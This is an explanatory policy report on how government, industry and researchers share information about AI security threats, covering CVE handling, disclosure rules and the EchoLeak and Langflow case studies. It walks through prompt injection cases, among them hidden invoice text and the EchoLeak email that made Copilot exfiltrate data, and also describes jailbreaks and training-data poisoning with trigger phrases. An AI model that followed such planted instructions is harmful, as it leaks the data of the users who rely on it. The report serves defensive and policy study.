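# Sharing Information on AI Security Threats and Vulnerabilities Between Government and Industry

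## What is shared about AI security, and between whom

AI developers, the businesses that use their systems, independent researchers and government agencies share information with one another about attacks that involve AI and the weaknesses that make those attacks possible. Most of the methods they use come from ordinary cybersecurity, where industries began setting up formal exchanges in the late 1990s.

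Each of these parties holds only part of the evidence of an attack. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices, and one invoice contains, in white letters on a white page, an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The assistant does so. The wholesaler's staff can see some unfamiliar outgoing traffic, if they look. The model's developer has the request in its logs, among millions of others, but doesn't know that anyone lost anything. A university researcher discovered months ago that the same wording works on three companies' models, and told one of them. A government agency knows the outside address from an earlier theft. Together the four could work out what happened and probably who did it, but none of them can do so alone, and the attacker sends the same invoice to another wholesaler. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues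 (2026) describe this problem as common among the leading AI developers and their customers, and say that other organisations often learn of an attack only when it happens again. The specialists they consulted ranked better information sharing as the field's second most important priority, behind a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage of AI assets.

Policy papers use "AI security" for at least three different problems. One is the AI-specific vulnerability, a weakness that a system has because it contains an AI model. In prompt injection, someone hides text in material that an AI system reads, such as an invoice, and the system follows it as if it came from the user, who is usually the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Data poisoning happens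 earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears.

People also use AI to attack systems that may contain no AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how criminals use it to automate the writing of malicious software and to generate phishing messages that imitate official letters. AI models also find flaws in ordinary software. For example, a model could find a memory error in a mail server's code that human reviewers had missed for years. This would be an AI-found vulnerability, but both the flaw and its repair would be of a familiar kind. The United States has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for such discoveries.

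Flaws in AI systems are the main subject here. Attacks made with AI and flaws found by AI are included because the same agencies, industry bodies and company security teams handle all three, largely with procedures that predate modern AI.

### How people disclose an ordinary vulnerability

A flaw in a payroll program might let any employee read everyone's salary. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides handling such a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

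A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor's staff try to reproduce it, since some reports are wrong and others lack the detail needed to act on them, and decide how urgent it is. They then write a fix, or patch. The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known software vulnerabilities, with a record that gives its root cause and estimated severity. The US standards institute NIST adds severity scores and product details in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The vendor publishes a notice to customers. Finally, each customer installs the patch, which is often the slowest step.

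In coordinated disclosure, the maker of a product hears about a flaw first, and the public hears only once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote advice for vendors in July 2026 with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, titled *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. The agencies suggest that a vendor answer a researcher within two or three business days, let the researcher check the fix, and publish its notices where customers can read them without a login or subscription. They warn against "silent fixes", in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are far less likely to install an update if they don't know its purpose. They also recommend that vendors offer safe harbour by stating in advance that they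 authorise good-faith research and will not sue over it.

Keeping a flaw secret also carries risks. Someone else may discover it independently, and each extra party who knows of it can leak it. Researchers also cannot wait indefinitely for a vendor to reply. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows CISA, when it acts as go-between, to publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt to reach an unresponsive vendor, whether or not a patch is available. According to CERT/CC, everyone involved repeatedly faces two questions: what to do with the knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?"

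### How threat information travels

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that somebody might use, while threat information covers who the attackers are, how they work and what they are attacking now. The smallest unit of threat information is the indicator, a concrete trace that others can search for. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016) lists examples such as the address of a server that controls malicious software, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and the subject line of a phishing email. A bank that finds a malicious file on one computer can send its fingerprint to other banks, whose software then searches for it automatically. Descriptions of an attacker's methods take more work to use but stay accurate for longer, because attackers can change servers more easily than methods.

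Much of this information passes through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies that each serve one industry. After a presidential directive in May 1998, the US government asked every critical infrastructure sector to set one up. The first appeared by 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. An ISAC collects and analyses reports from its members, then sends out warnings and advice. The National Council of ISACs now has 28 member organisations.

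Participation in industry sharing centers is uneven. A New York State survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's 2015 *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* found that 60% of large banking organisations but only 25% of small ones belonged to the financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, although its lowest membership tier was free. The food industry's ISAC closed because its members shared too little.

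Members and agencies mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that say how far a recipient may pass something on. The current version dates from August 2022. In CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the labels have these meanings:

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's own organisation who need it |
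| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need it |
| GREEN | The wider community (by default, everyone in cyber defence), but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, an ordinary ISAC member who receives an AMBER warning may not forward it to fellow members, though the ISAC's management may if the source sent it to the ISAC. If the warning is marked AMBER+STRICT, even the management must first ask the source for permission. The labels have no legal force. They work because people who ignore them stop receiving information, and because some bodies adopt them as their own rules, as the financial industry did in FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

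The protocol defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A wholesaler that rents a language model from an AI developer buys no such service, so the developer is probably not allowed to forward an AMBER warning to it. CISA does allow a recipient of restricted information to act on it to protect outsiders without showing them the document. The developer could therefore block the attack for every customer without telling any of them. This would protect customers from then on, but they would not learn whether they had already lost data.

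Classification also makes it harder for governments to share information with companies. NIST notes that security clearances are slow and expensive to get, and that many companies employ people who cannot hold one because they are not US citizens.

### Where AI models do not fit

An analyst can check the payroll flaw by following the steps in the report and seeing whether the salaries appear. Flaws in language models are harder to confirm because the models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail nine times and work on the tenth. If a piece of hidden text succeeds in 2% of attempts, an analyst who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing and closing the report, while an attacker who sends it to 1,000 companies can expect about 20 successes. The analyst also needs to know precisely what to test. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues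 (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, that they need the model, its version, the route by which the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. The model's name is the only one of these details that most reporting forms request in a standard way.

The salary flaw affects one program, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too, so several developers may need to hear about it. Longpre and colleagues, who call such flaws universal, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the 12 systems, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, take reports only about the company's own products. Eight have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients do not forward reports by default. A researcher who finds a universal flaw therefore has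 to report it separately to each developer, on forms that range from 7 fields to 53. Many researchers did not know that these channels existed, and some jailbreaks are just posted on social media. Comparing forms and policies does not show how many reports recipients passed on, so the view that they rarely do so remains an impression, though it is shared by people who file reports and people who receive them.

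Longpre and colleagues built a tool that turns one submission into a standard report for several recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a coordination centre where recipients subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for instance, would receive every report tagged with the name of its Llama model, and an agency would receive every report tagged as a cybersecurity matter. Either approach would save researchers some repeated work. Subscriptions would also send working attacks to more people before anyone has a defence, which adds to the risk of leaks that ordinary embargoes already carry.

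A defence may never reduce an attack's chance of success to zero. In the payroll program, an engineer can find and replace the faulty lines. A language model has no such lines to replace, and it takes in the wholesaler's request and the supplier's invoice as one run of text, with no hard boundary between instructions it should follow and text it should only read. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs, return to an earlier version or restrict what the assistant may do. These measures lower the chance of success or limit the damage. Coordinated disclosure depends on a date when the fix is ready and it becomes safe to discuss the vulnerability. If a developer has cut the success rate from 40% to 2%, it is hard to say whether that date has come.

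The last step is different when the model runs on the developer's servers and the wholesaler only sends text to it and gets text back. As CERT/CC points out, a cloud provider can be both vendor and deployer. This is an advantage because one change protects every customer the same afternoon. But the wholesaler cannot install a fix itself and may have no way to verify that anything changed. It can take cruder measures, such as switching off the assistant or cutting its access to the customer list, but only if somebody tells it there is a problem. The CVE system developed around products that customers patch, and EchoLeak, a flaw in an AI assistant, showed the system's limits.

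The indicators used to detect conventional cyberattacks work only partly for AI threats. Krawczyk and colleagues list malicious model files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, with file fingerprints that security teams can search for. An attacker can change a file's fingerprint by altering the file slightly, so they also review methods for matching similar files. Prompt injections are harder still to identify because the same instruction can be worded in many ways. Krawczyk and colleagues also find no widely accepted standard for classifying AI weaknesses. The open AI Vulnerability Database, one attempt to list them, had only 40 vulnerabilities when they looked.

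Lucas, a participant in CISA's exercise on AI incidents, argues in *Thoughts* that AI doesn't need special treatment because it is a technique that existing fields will absorb, and their processes and sharing arrangements are sturdy enough to adapt. This seems right for attacks made with AI, but is less convincing for weaknesses in the models themselves. A phishing email written by a model still has a sender and a link, which are both indicators, and a flaw that AI finds in a mail server gets a CVE number and a patch like any other. Gekker and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They write that leaks of personal data through an AI system fit established procedures, but theft of a model or manipulation through its inputs largely does not.

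### Who bears the cost

Better forms would not help much if companies would rather keep quiet, and they have reasons to. Writing a report takes staff time, while the benefit goes to others. A company that admits to a breach may lose customers, and its lawyers worry about privacy and antitrust law. What it learned at its own expense may also help a competitor.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, put this into a simple model. Every firm gains an amount G from each other firm that shares, and loses an amount L if it shares itself. Take five firms, with G at $30,000 and L at $60,000. (The Congressional Research Service put the cost of sharing, including membership of an organisation, at probably under $100,000.) One firm's result, in thousands of dollars, then depends on the other four as follows:

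| Other firms that share | If this firm shares | If it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 0 |
| 1 | −30 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 60 | 120 |

In every row, the firm makes $60,000 more by keeping quiet. All five firms can see this, so none shares and each makes nothing, although each would have made $60,000 if all had shared. Firms do better when all share than when none do if G is greater than L divided by the number of other firms ($15,000 here). Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that takes others' information but gives none is free riding.

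The payoff from sharing depends on the number of firms, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. With three firms instead of five and the same G and L, each firm nets zero even if all of them share (two gains of $30,000 minus a cost of $60,000). The calculation also leaves out customers, who are most of those who would gain from a warning about a universal flaw.

Firms have more reason to share when they deal with the same firms year after year. A firm that keeps quiet while the other four share makes an extra $60,000 this year. If the others respond by never sharing again, it loses $60,000 in every later year, which leaves it worse off unless it values each year's money at less than half the previous year's. However, when a member of an exchange reports nothing for six months, the others cannot easily tell whether it had nothing to report or hid a breach. Naghizadeh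 and Liu show that even imperfect evidence can sustain cooperation among sufficiently patient firms, whether it comes from an outside body that rates members' reports or from the members' pooled impressions of one another.

The other approach is to make L smaller. Some ISACs let members report anonymously, which reduces the risk to their reputations. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) to reduce the legal risk. It is unclear how large L is. The Congressional Research Service saw some evidence that companies exaggerate it, while market studies that Naghizadeh and Liu cite found that share prices fell after companies announced breaches. Whatever the true size of L, companies decide based on what their managers expect, and the council of ISACs told government auditors that the benefits of sharing are hard to discern while the risks are "direct and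 foreseeable". After the CISA exercise, Lucas similarly suspected that fear of using channels may be a bigger problem than a lack of them. Lucas also thought "information sharing" was too broad a name for a problem that differs with each pair of sender and receiver.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Governments can also simply require companies to speak. That is a different activity from voluntary exchange, and both differ from dealing with the attack. Slides for a workshop on 14 May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), set the three apart like this:

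| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Two-way or many-way |
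| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the wholesaler's case, response means that the wholesaler switches off the assistant, the developer blocks the hidden text, and the two compare logs. Reporting is the formal notice that a law may require one or both of them to send to an authority if the incident meets the law's definition. Sharing covers what the developer tells its rivals about the hidden text's wording, and what the researcher could have told all three developers months earlier. The NIST definition of sharing lists frontier AI developers, researchers, governments and civil society as the parties. It leaves out businesses that only use the models, though they are often the first to be hurt.

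The workshop material warns people who design reporting systems that a deadline can be too short for proper analysis, and that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the ability to respond. Sharing arrangements can also trigger reporting obligations by accident. If a developer describes a suspicious episode to an industry group to be helpful, the description may count as knowledge of an incident and start the legal deadline for reporting it. The developer's lawyers will then advise it to share less next time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association through which leading AI developers exchange such information, takes no part in mandatory reporting.

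## EchoLeak: a flaw in an AI assistant and the public vulnerability records

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files to answer employees' questions. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email contained a prompt injection worded like ordinary business correspondence, which had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot could then read the email alongside internal documents and follow the attacker's instructions. Copilot's reply contained private information, formatted so that the employee's software sent it to the attacker while displaying the reply. The employee did not have to click on anything and would have noticed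 at most what looked like a broken image.

Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Who knew of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs finds the flaw and reports it | Aim Labs and Microsoft |
| By April | Microsoft makes partial repairs | Aim Labs and Microsoft |
| May | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers | Aim Labs and Microsoft |
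| 11 June | Microsoft publishes a notice under the number CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs publishes its research | Everyone |

Customers therefore learned of EchoLeak about five months after Microsoft did, and between 11 and 41 days after the fix. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft told them they needed to take no action and that nobody had exploited the flaw. Customers had to rely largely on Microsoft's word for the second statement. An attacker could have Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so employees would have seen no sign of a theft, and Microsoft was better placed than any customer to look for one.

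If customers had known in February, they could have switched Copilot off or kept outside email away from it. But attackers would have known too, which is the usual argument for an embargo, and this one seems to have worked. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, so customers eventually got some control.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection used to take data out of a working commercial AI system, which is a little generous because the only people known to have used it are the researchers who found it. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. A prompt injection flaw in the software development platform GitLab also got a CVE number four months before EchoLeak did.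 But few flaws of this kind have such a complete public history.

### Who gives out CVE numbers

Microsoft is a CVE Numbering Authority and assigned EchoLeak's CVE number itself. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that there were more than 530 of these authorities. They include software makers, research groups, national agencies and companies that run bug bounties, and each has an agreed scope, such as "our own products". Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose scope fits best, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number.

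An authority should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw falls within its scope, and someone has published the flaw or will. It must not number a flaw that will stay secret. The program also recommends publishing and numbering any flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires someone other than the maker to act or assess a risk.

A maker cannot block the record of a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines to assign it a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have a different authority assign a number within another 72 hours. A reluctant maker can therefore delay the number by about six days, provided everyone else meets the deadlines. The researcher's position is weaker before the flaw is public, because a maker that denies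 the flaw exists can force the researcher into a dispute procedure.

The rules mention AI in only one sentence, which bars an authority from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services. More detailed guidance has been slow to arrive. In January 2025, the month of Aim Labs' report, a working group was drafting a document on AI for the CVE Board (2025), which governs the program. By October the Board had a draft playbook for companies that release AI products, and was still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in the loading of model files. According to the draft, most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves.

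A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw and link to a public source. Customers normally check the version numbers first to compare them with what they have installed. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, keeps a copy of the EchoLeak record that has a dash instead of a version number for Copilot.

### Three flaws and the rules

Some programs that load AI models will also run any code hidden in the model file, so a downloaded model can take over the computer. This bug in AI software gets a CVE record like any other bug. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* places the fault in the loading program, because switching to a safer file format removes the risk without changing the model. Such records are common. Expel, a security company, tracks 50 CVEs associated with Anthropic's Claude, including one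 in the coding tool Claude Code that let attackers run commands until users updated to version 1.0.111. Businesses may still miss a recorded flaw, since by Expel's count scanning tools cover only 44% of the Claude flaws.

A prompt injection in a particular product can also qualify. EchoLeak exposed confidential data in a named product whose maker could repair it, which is enough under the program's definition of a vulnerability. The earlier GitLab flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). Its record, which GCVE also reproduces, lists the exact versions that need an update and classifies the flaw under CWE-1427, a category specifically for failures to neutralise input to a language model. Both flaws received a number because they exposed data. Bypassing Copilot's prompt injection filter would probably not have been enough alone,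 because the program advises against counting the bypass of a detection method that is widely known to be imperfect.

Even so, a flaw like EchoLeak could go without a record at another company. OpenAI is also a numbering authority, and under the policy it published in November (OpenAI, 2025), it generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. If someone found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's servers, OpenAI would probably fix it without assigning a CVE number. This approach is defensible because customers have nothing to install and security teams already have more records than they can read. But a wholesaler whose customer list may have leaked still has to assess its risk, and the program recommends a record in that situation. OpenAI's policy also comes close to using cloud hosting as the sole basis for a decision, although the word "generally"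 leaves room for exceptions. The CVE program has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so it clearly expects records for cloud services.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is the hardest of these to fit into the public vulnerability records. Suppose one prompt makes three companies' models give instructions for a weapon. No private data leaks, the services keep running, and the attacker gains no access to anyone's computer. The CVE program advises authorities not to treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy. A researcher could reply that the definition of a vulnerability also covers violations of an "implicit security policy", and that a developer's ban on weapon instructions is such a policy. The developer could answer that refusal training, like a spam filter, is a defence that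 everybody expects to fail sometimes.

If the researcher won that argument, the jailbreak would get three CVE numbers. Products share a number when they share the faulty code and should get separate numbers when they don't, and as far as an outsider can tell, the three companies' models have no code in common. Readers couldn't learn from the numbers alone that the same wording works on all three. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks among the leading developers does not depend on CVE.

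NVIDIA argues that this exclusion is right because a CVE number should help users find and repair something specific. All language models are open to hostile prompts to some degree, so a CVE for one model's susceptibility would only restate a general fact. NVIDIA makes one exception for poisoned training data that plants a hidden behaviour in a particular model file, because users can identify and replace that file. NVIDIA releases its own models and would have to handle such records, so it isn't neutral. Its argument is sound for susceptibility in general but less convincing for a specific jailbreak, because a developer can test the wording, block it and tell others about it, and would benefit from a common name for it.

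The AI flaws that do get records are also hard to count. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents that classed each CVE record from 2021 to 2025 as unrelated to AI, a problem in the AI supply chain, or an attack on AI itself.

### A proposal for the flaws that CVE leaves out

In March 2025, while Microsoft was still repairing Copilot, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI, including jailbreaks and harmful biases as well as security holes.

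They wanted researchers to file a standard report that would identify the system and its version, describe the flaw and the policy it violates, and estimate how severe the flaw is and how often it occurs. The frequency estimate would keep an analyst from closing a report after a few failed attempts to reproduce the flaw. Researchers would also follow agreed rules of engagement, which would help developers tell testers from attackers.

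The legal part of the proposal is meant to protect researchers who test AI models. Testing a model for jailbreaks means trying to defeat its safeguards, which a developer's terms of service may forbid, so the researcher risks a closed account or a lawsuit. Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue, however, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes testing for racial bias or weapon instructions. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues therefore asked developers to set up disclosure programs with a broad scope and to promise legal safe harbour to researchers who follow the rules.

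They also called for shared infrastructure that would carry a report to every affected developer. AI Village, a group that organises public tests of AI models, had already proposed borrowing from CVE. Its *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes the smallest set of changes that would let the existing CVE process handle flaws in machine learning. The proposal came out of the group's first public testing event, and its author conceded that it was mostly untested.

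Developers and agencies have since taken up parts of the proposal. *FLARE-AI*, which Longpre also helped to write, provides a tool for standard reports, but the companies' own forms still differ widely. Legal protection has advanced mainly through advice. In July 2026, CISA and its partner agencies issued a non-binding recommendation that vendors offer safe harbour. The CVE program went further in August, at least for flaws that qualify for a number. Every numbering authority must now offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that would restrict publication. An authority that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first on the request, and the researcher can take it elsewhere. The rule should help researchers who would otherwise have to agree to a bug bounty's secrecy terms to request a number, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits.

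Routing has changed least, and the researcher with the three-company jailbreak still has to write to all three.

### Separate collections for AI

Several organisations keep AI collections outside the CVE system. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the most similar to CVE, with a numbered entry for each weakness. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE program with funding from CISA, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. In October 2024 MITRE added an incident-sharing scheme, in which companies submit reports of attacks on their AI systems and a trusted group of contributors receives anonymised versions. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI. Most of the details below come from a review by Krawczyk and colleagues.

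| Collection | Contents | Size | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Weaknesses in models and data, including bias and poor performance | 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, the latest from 2025 | Little on systems in actual use; few new entries |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack methods such as data poisoning and evasion of detection | One study found 89 attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database together | Describes methods, so a business cannot look up whether its product is vulnerable |
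| MITRE's incident sharing | Anonymised accounts of attacks and failures | No public count | Outsiders cannot see the accounts or judge how useful they are |
| AI Incident Database | Harm and near-harm involving AI | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026 | Seldom records the technical cause or the attacker's intent |

The sizes are not comparable because each collection counts something different. One of AVID's 2025 reports describes a model that rates the sentiment of "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This is a real defect, but it involves no attack. The AI Incident Database includes a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car and a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. These entries are useful to people who study AI harms. A security team cannot use any of the four collections to find out whether its AI assistant has an open flaw and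 whether the maker has fixed it.

ATLAS is the most useful of them for daily defence, because security teams can add its descriptions of attackers' methods directly to the threat information they already use. It could help a company recognise an attack of the same general type as EchoLeak, but the company would not learn from it that Microsoft fixed Copilot in May.

### More records than anyone can process

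Moving AI flaws into the CVE system would add to a list that is already growing very fast. Numbering authorities published 48,171 CVEs in 2025. By mid-April 2026 they had published another 18,247, or 174 a day, up from an average of 132 a day in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams had forecast about 50,000 for 2026, while Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, expected 70,135. At 174 a day, the year's total would be about 63,500. AI models that find flaws in ordinary software account for some of the growth, though submissions had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

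In 2025 NIST added severity scores and product details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in the NVD, a record, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. At that rate, a year with 70,000 new CVEs would leave some 28,000 without them. Unable to keep up, NIST stopped trying to process every CVE on 15 April 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it still automatically processes flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. It aims to process those in CISA's catalogue within one business day. All other CVEs stay in the database with the label "Not Scheduled", and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST is also giving that label to its unprocessed records from before March 2026.

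EchoLeak would not have entered the first group, because nobody is known to have exploited it. It might have entered the second, since federal agencies use Microsoft's products. A similar flaw in a start-up's invoice assistant would probably enter none of the groups until someone used it to attack the start-up's customers. The maker can still put a severity score in its own record, and CISA adds data to some records, as it did for EchoLeak. But many businesses use NIST's scores and product lists to decide what to repair first, and these will often be missing for less common AI tools.

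At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Gamblin argued that CVE exists to give flaws names and that a longer list does not mean greater danger, since only a small fraction of flaws ever need urgent action. He is right about the danger, but more reports still mean more work, because somebody has to check each one before anyone knows whether it needs urgent action. Participants described duplicates, false positives and long AI-written submissions in which a genuine flaw was hard to find. Daniel Larson of CISA described particular pressure on the authorities of last resort, which number a flaw when no other authority will. A researcher would probably depend on them if an AI company declined to number a flaw on its servers.

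People inside the program also disagree about whether it can keep up. SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026) quotes Katie Noble, a CVE board member who works at Intel, warning that the program would be "left in the dust" with its present pace and tools. OODA Loop's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, said in August that the program "will find a way to scale".

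On 12 August 2026, NIST issued a formal request for information on rebuilding the NVD, with comments due by 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) highlights NIST's questions about whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment. NIST also asked which tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review, TechInformed reports. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system, of which the NVD is only one part. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a commentary written while the request was open, urged people to ask that the new design include companies' disclosure programs. That would matter for AI because these programs may hold the only record of flaws that never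 get a CVE number.

CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE program. At a conference on 14 April 2026, Cerkovnik said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in it. The program has since designed a six-month trial, described in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. Leading AI companies would become numbering authorities for the flaws that their models find in other organisations' products. A person would have to validate each finding, and the company would have to supply reproducible evidence and, where feasible, suggest a fix. The company could not number a flaw in a product whose maker is itself a numbering authority. For other products, it would have to wait 72 hours to give the maker time to choose another authority.

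The trial should improve reports about ordinary software. It doesn't change the existing rules, so a jailbreak would be no more likely to get a record than before.

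## Langflow: measuring the harm of one AI flaw to businesses, consumers and government

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents. Users connect boxes on a screen, which represent components such as a language model, a customer database and an email account, into a "flow" that answers questions or carries out tasks. Versions before 1.3.0 had a web address for checking users' Python code, and the server ran any code sent to it without requiring a login. Anyone who could reach the server over the internet could take it over. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found the flaw. Its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), dates from 7 April 2025.

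The flaw is a missing login check, an ordinary bug that attackers can exploit without tricking a model. It matters more in AI software because flows often contain the keys to everything they connect to. Criminals have used this flaw many times, whereas nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim.

### How the flaw scores 9.8

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight answers about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number, gave these answers under version 3.1 of the system, which attaches a fixed weight to each:

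| Component | Answer for Langflow | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Account needed | None | 0.85 |
| Action needed from a user | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (does the harm cross into other components?) | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
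| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

The first four weights give a figure for how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The last three give a figure for the damage. The formula combines them so that each further kind of damage adds less than the one before:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The two figures add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, 9.8. This is the highest possible score for a flaw with an unchanged scope, because the Langflow flaw has the worst rating on every other metric.

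The Langflow flaw's CVSS base score of 9.8 measures severity, meaning how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much of the system the attacker would then control. It leaves out how likely an attack is and what would follow from one, so the flaw scores 9.8 on both a student's empty test server and a hospital's appointment assistant. CVSS has optional components for adjusting the score to current threats and to a particular organisation, but most people see the base score.

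### Forecasts and known attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will observe a flaw being exploited in the next 30 days, according to Bitsight's *CVE-2026-55450 Details*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) lists an estimate of 93% for the Langflow flaw in July 2025. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-3248* lists a later estimate of 91%, which is higher than the estimate for 99.7% of flaws. These forecasts were sound but added little, because attacks had been public knowledge for months.

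CISA takes a simpler approach in its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA added the Langflow flaw on 5 May 2025 and gave federal agencies until 26 May, seven weeks after the flaw's publication, to deal with it, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*. VulnCheck had added it to its own list of exploited flaws on 12 April.

The catalogue's accuracy depends on what people tell CISA. In May 2025 CISA listed a flaw in Chromium, the code behind several web browsers, and withdrew it three weeks later after learning through its partners that nobody had exploited it (CISA, 2025). CISA also changes entries after publishing them. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, counted 59 entries that CISA switched to "known ransomware use" in 2025 without announcing it.

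A third method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), leads to a decision instead of a number. An assessor answers a few questions and follows a tree to a recommended action. CISA publishes its own answers to some of the questions, and OpenCVE's history shows how they changed for Langflow:

| Question | 8 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence | Yes |
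| Can attackers automate the attack? | No | Yes |
| How much control do they gain? | Total | Total |

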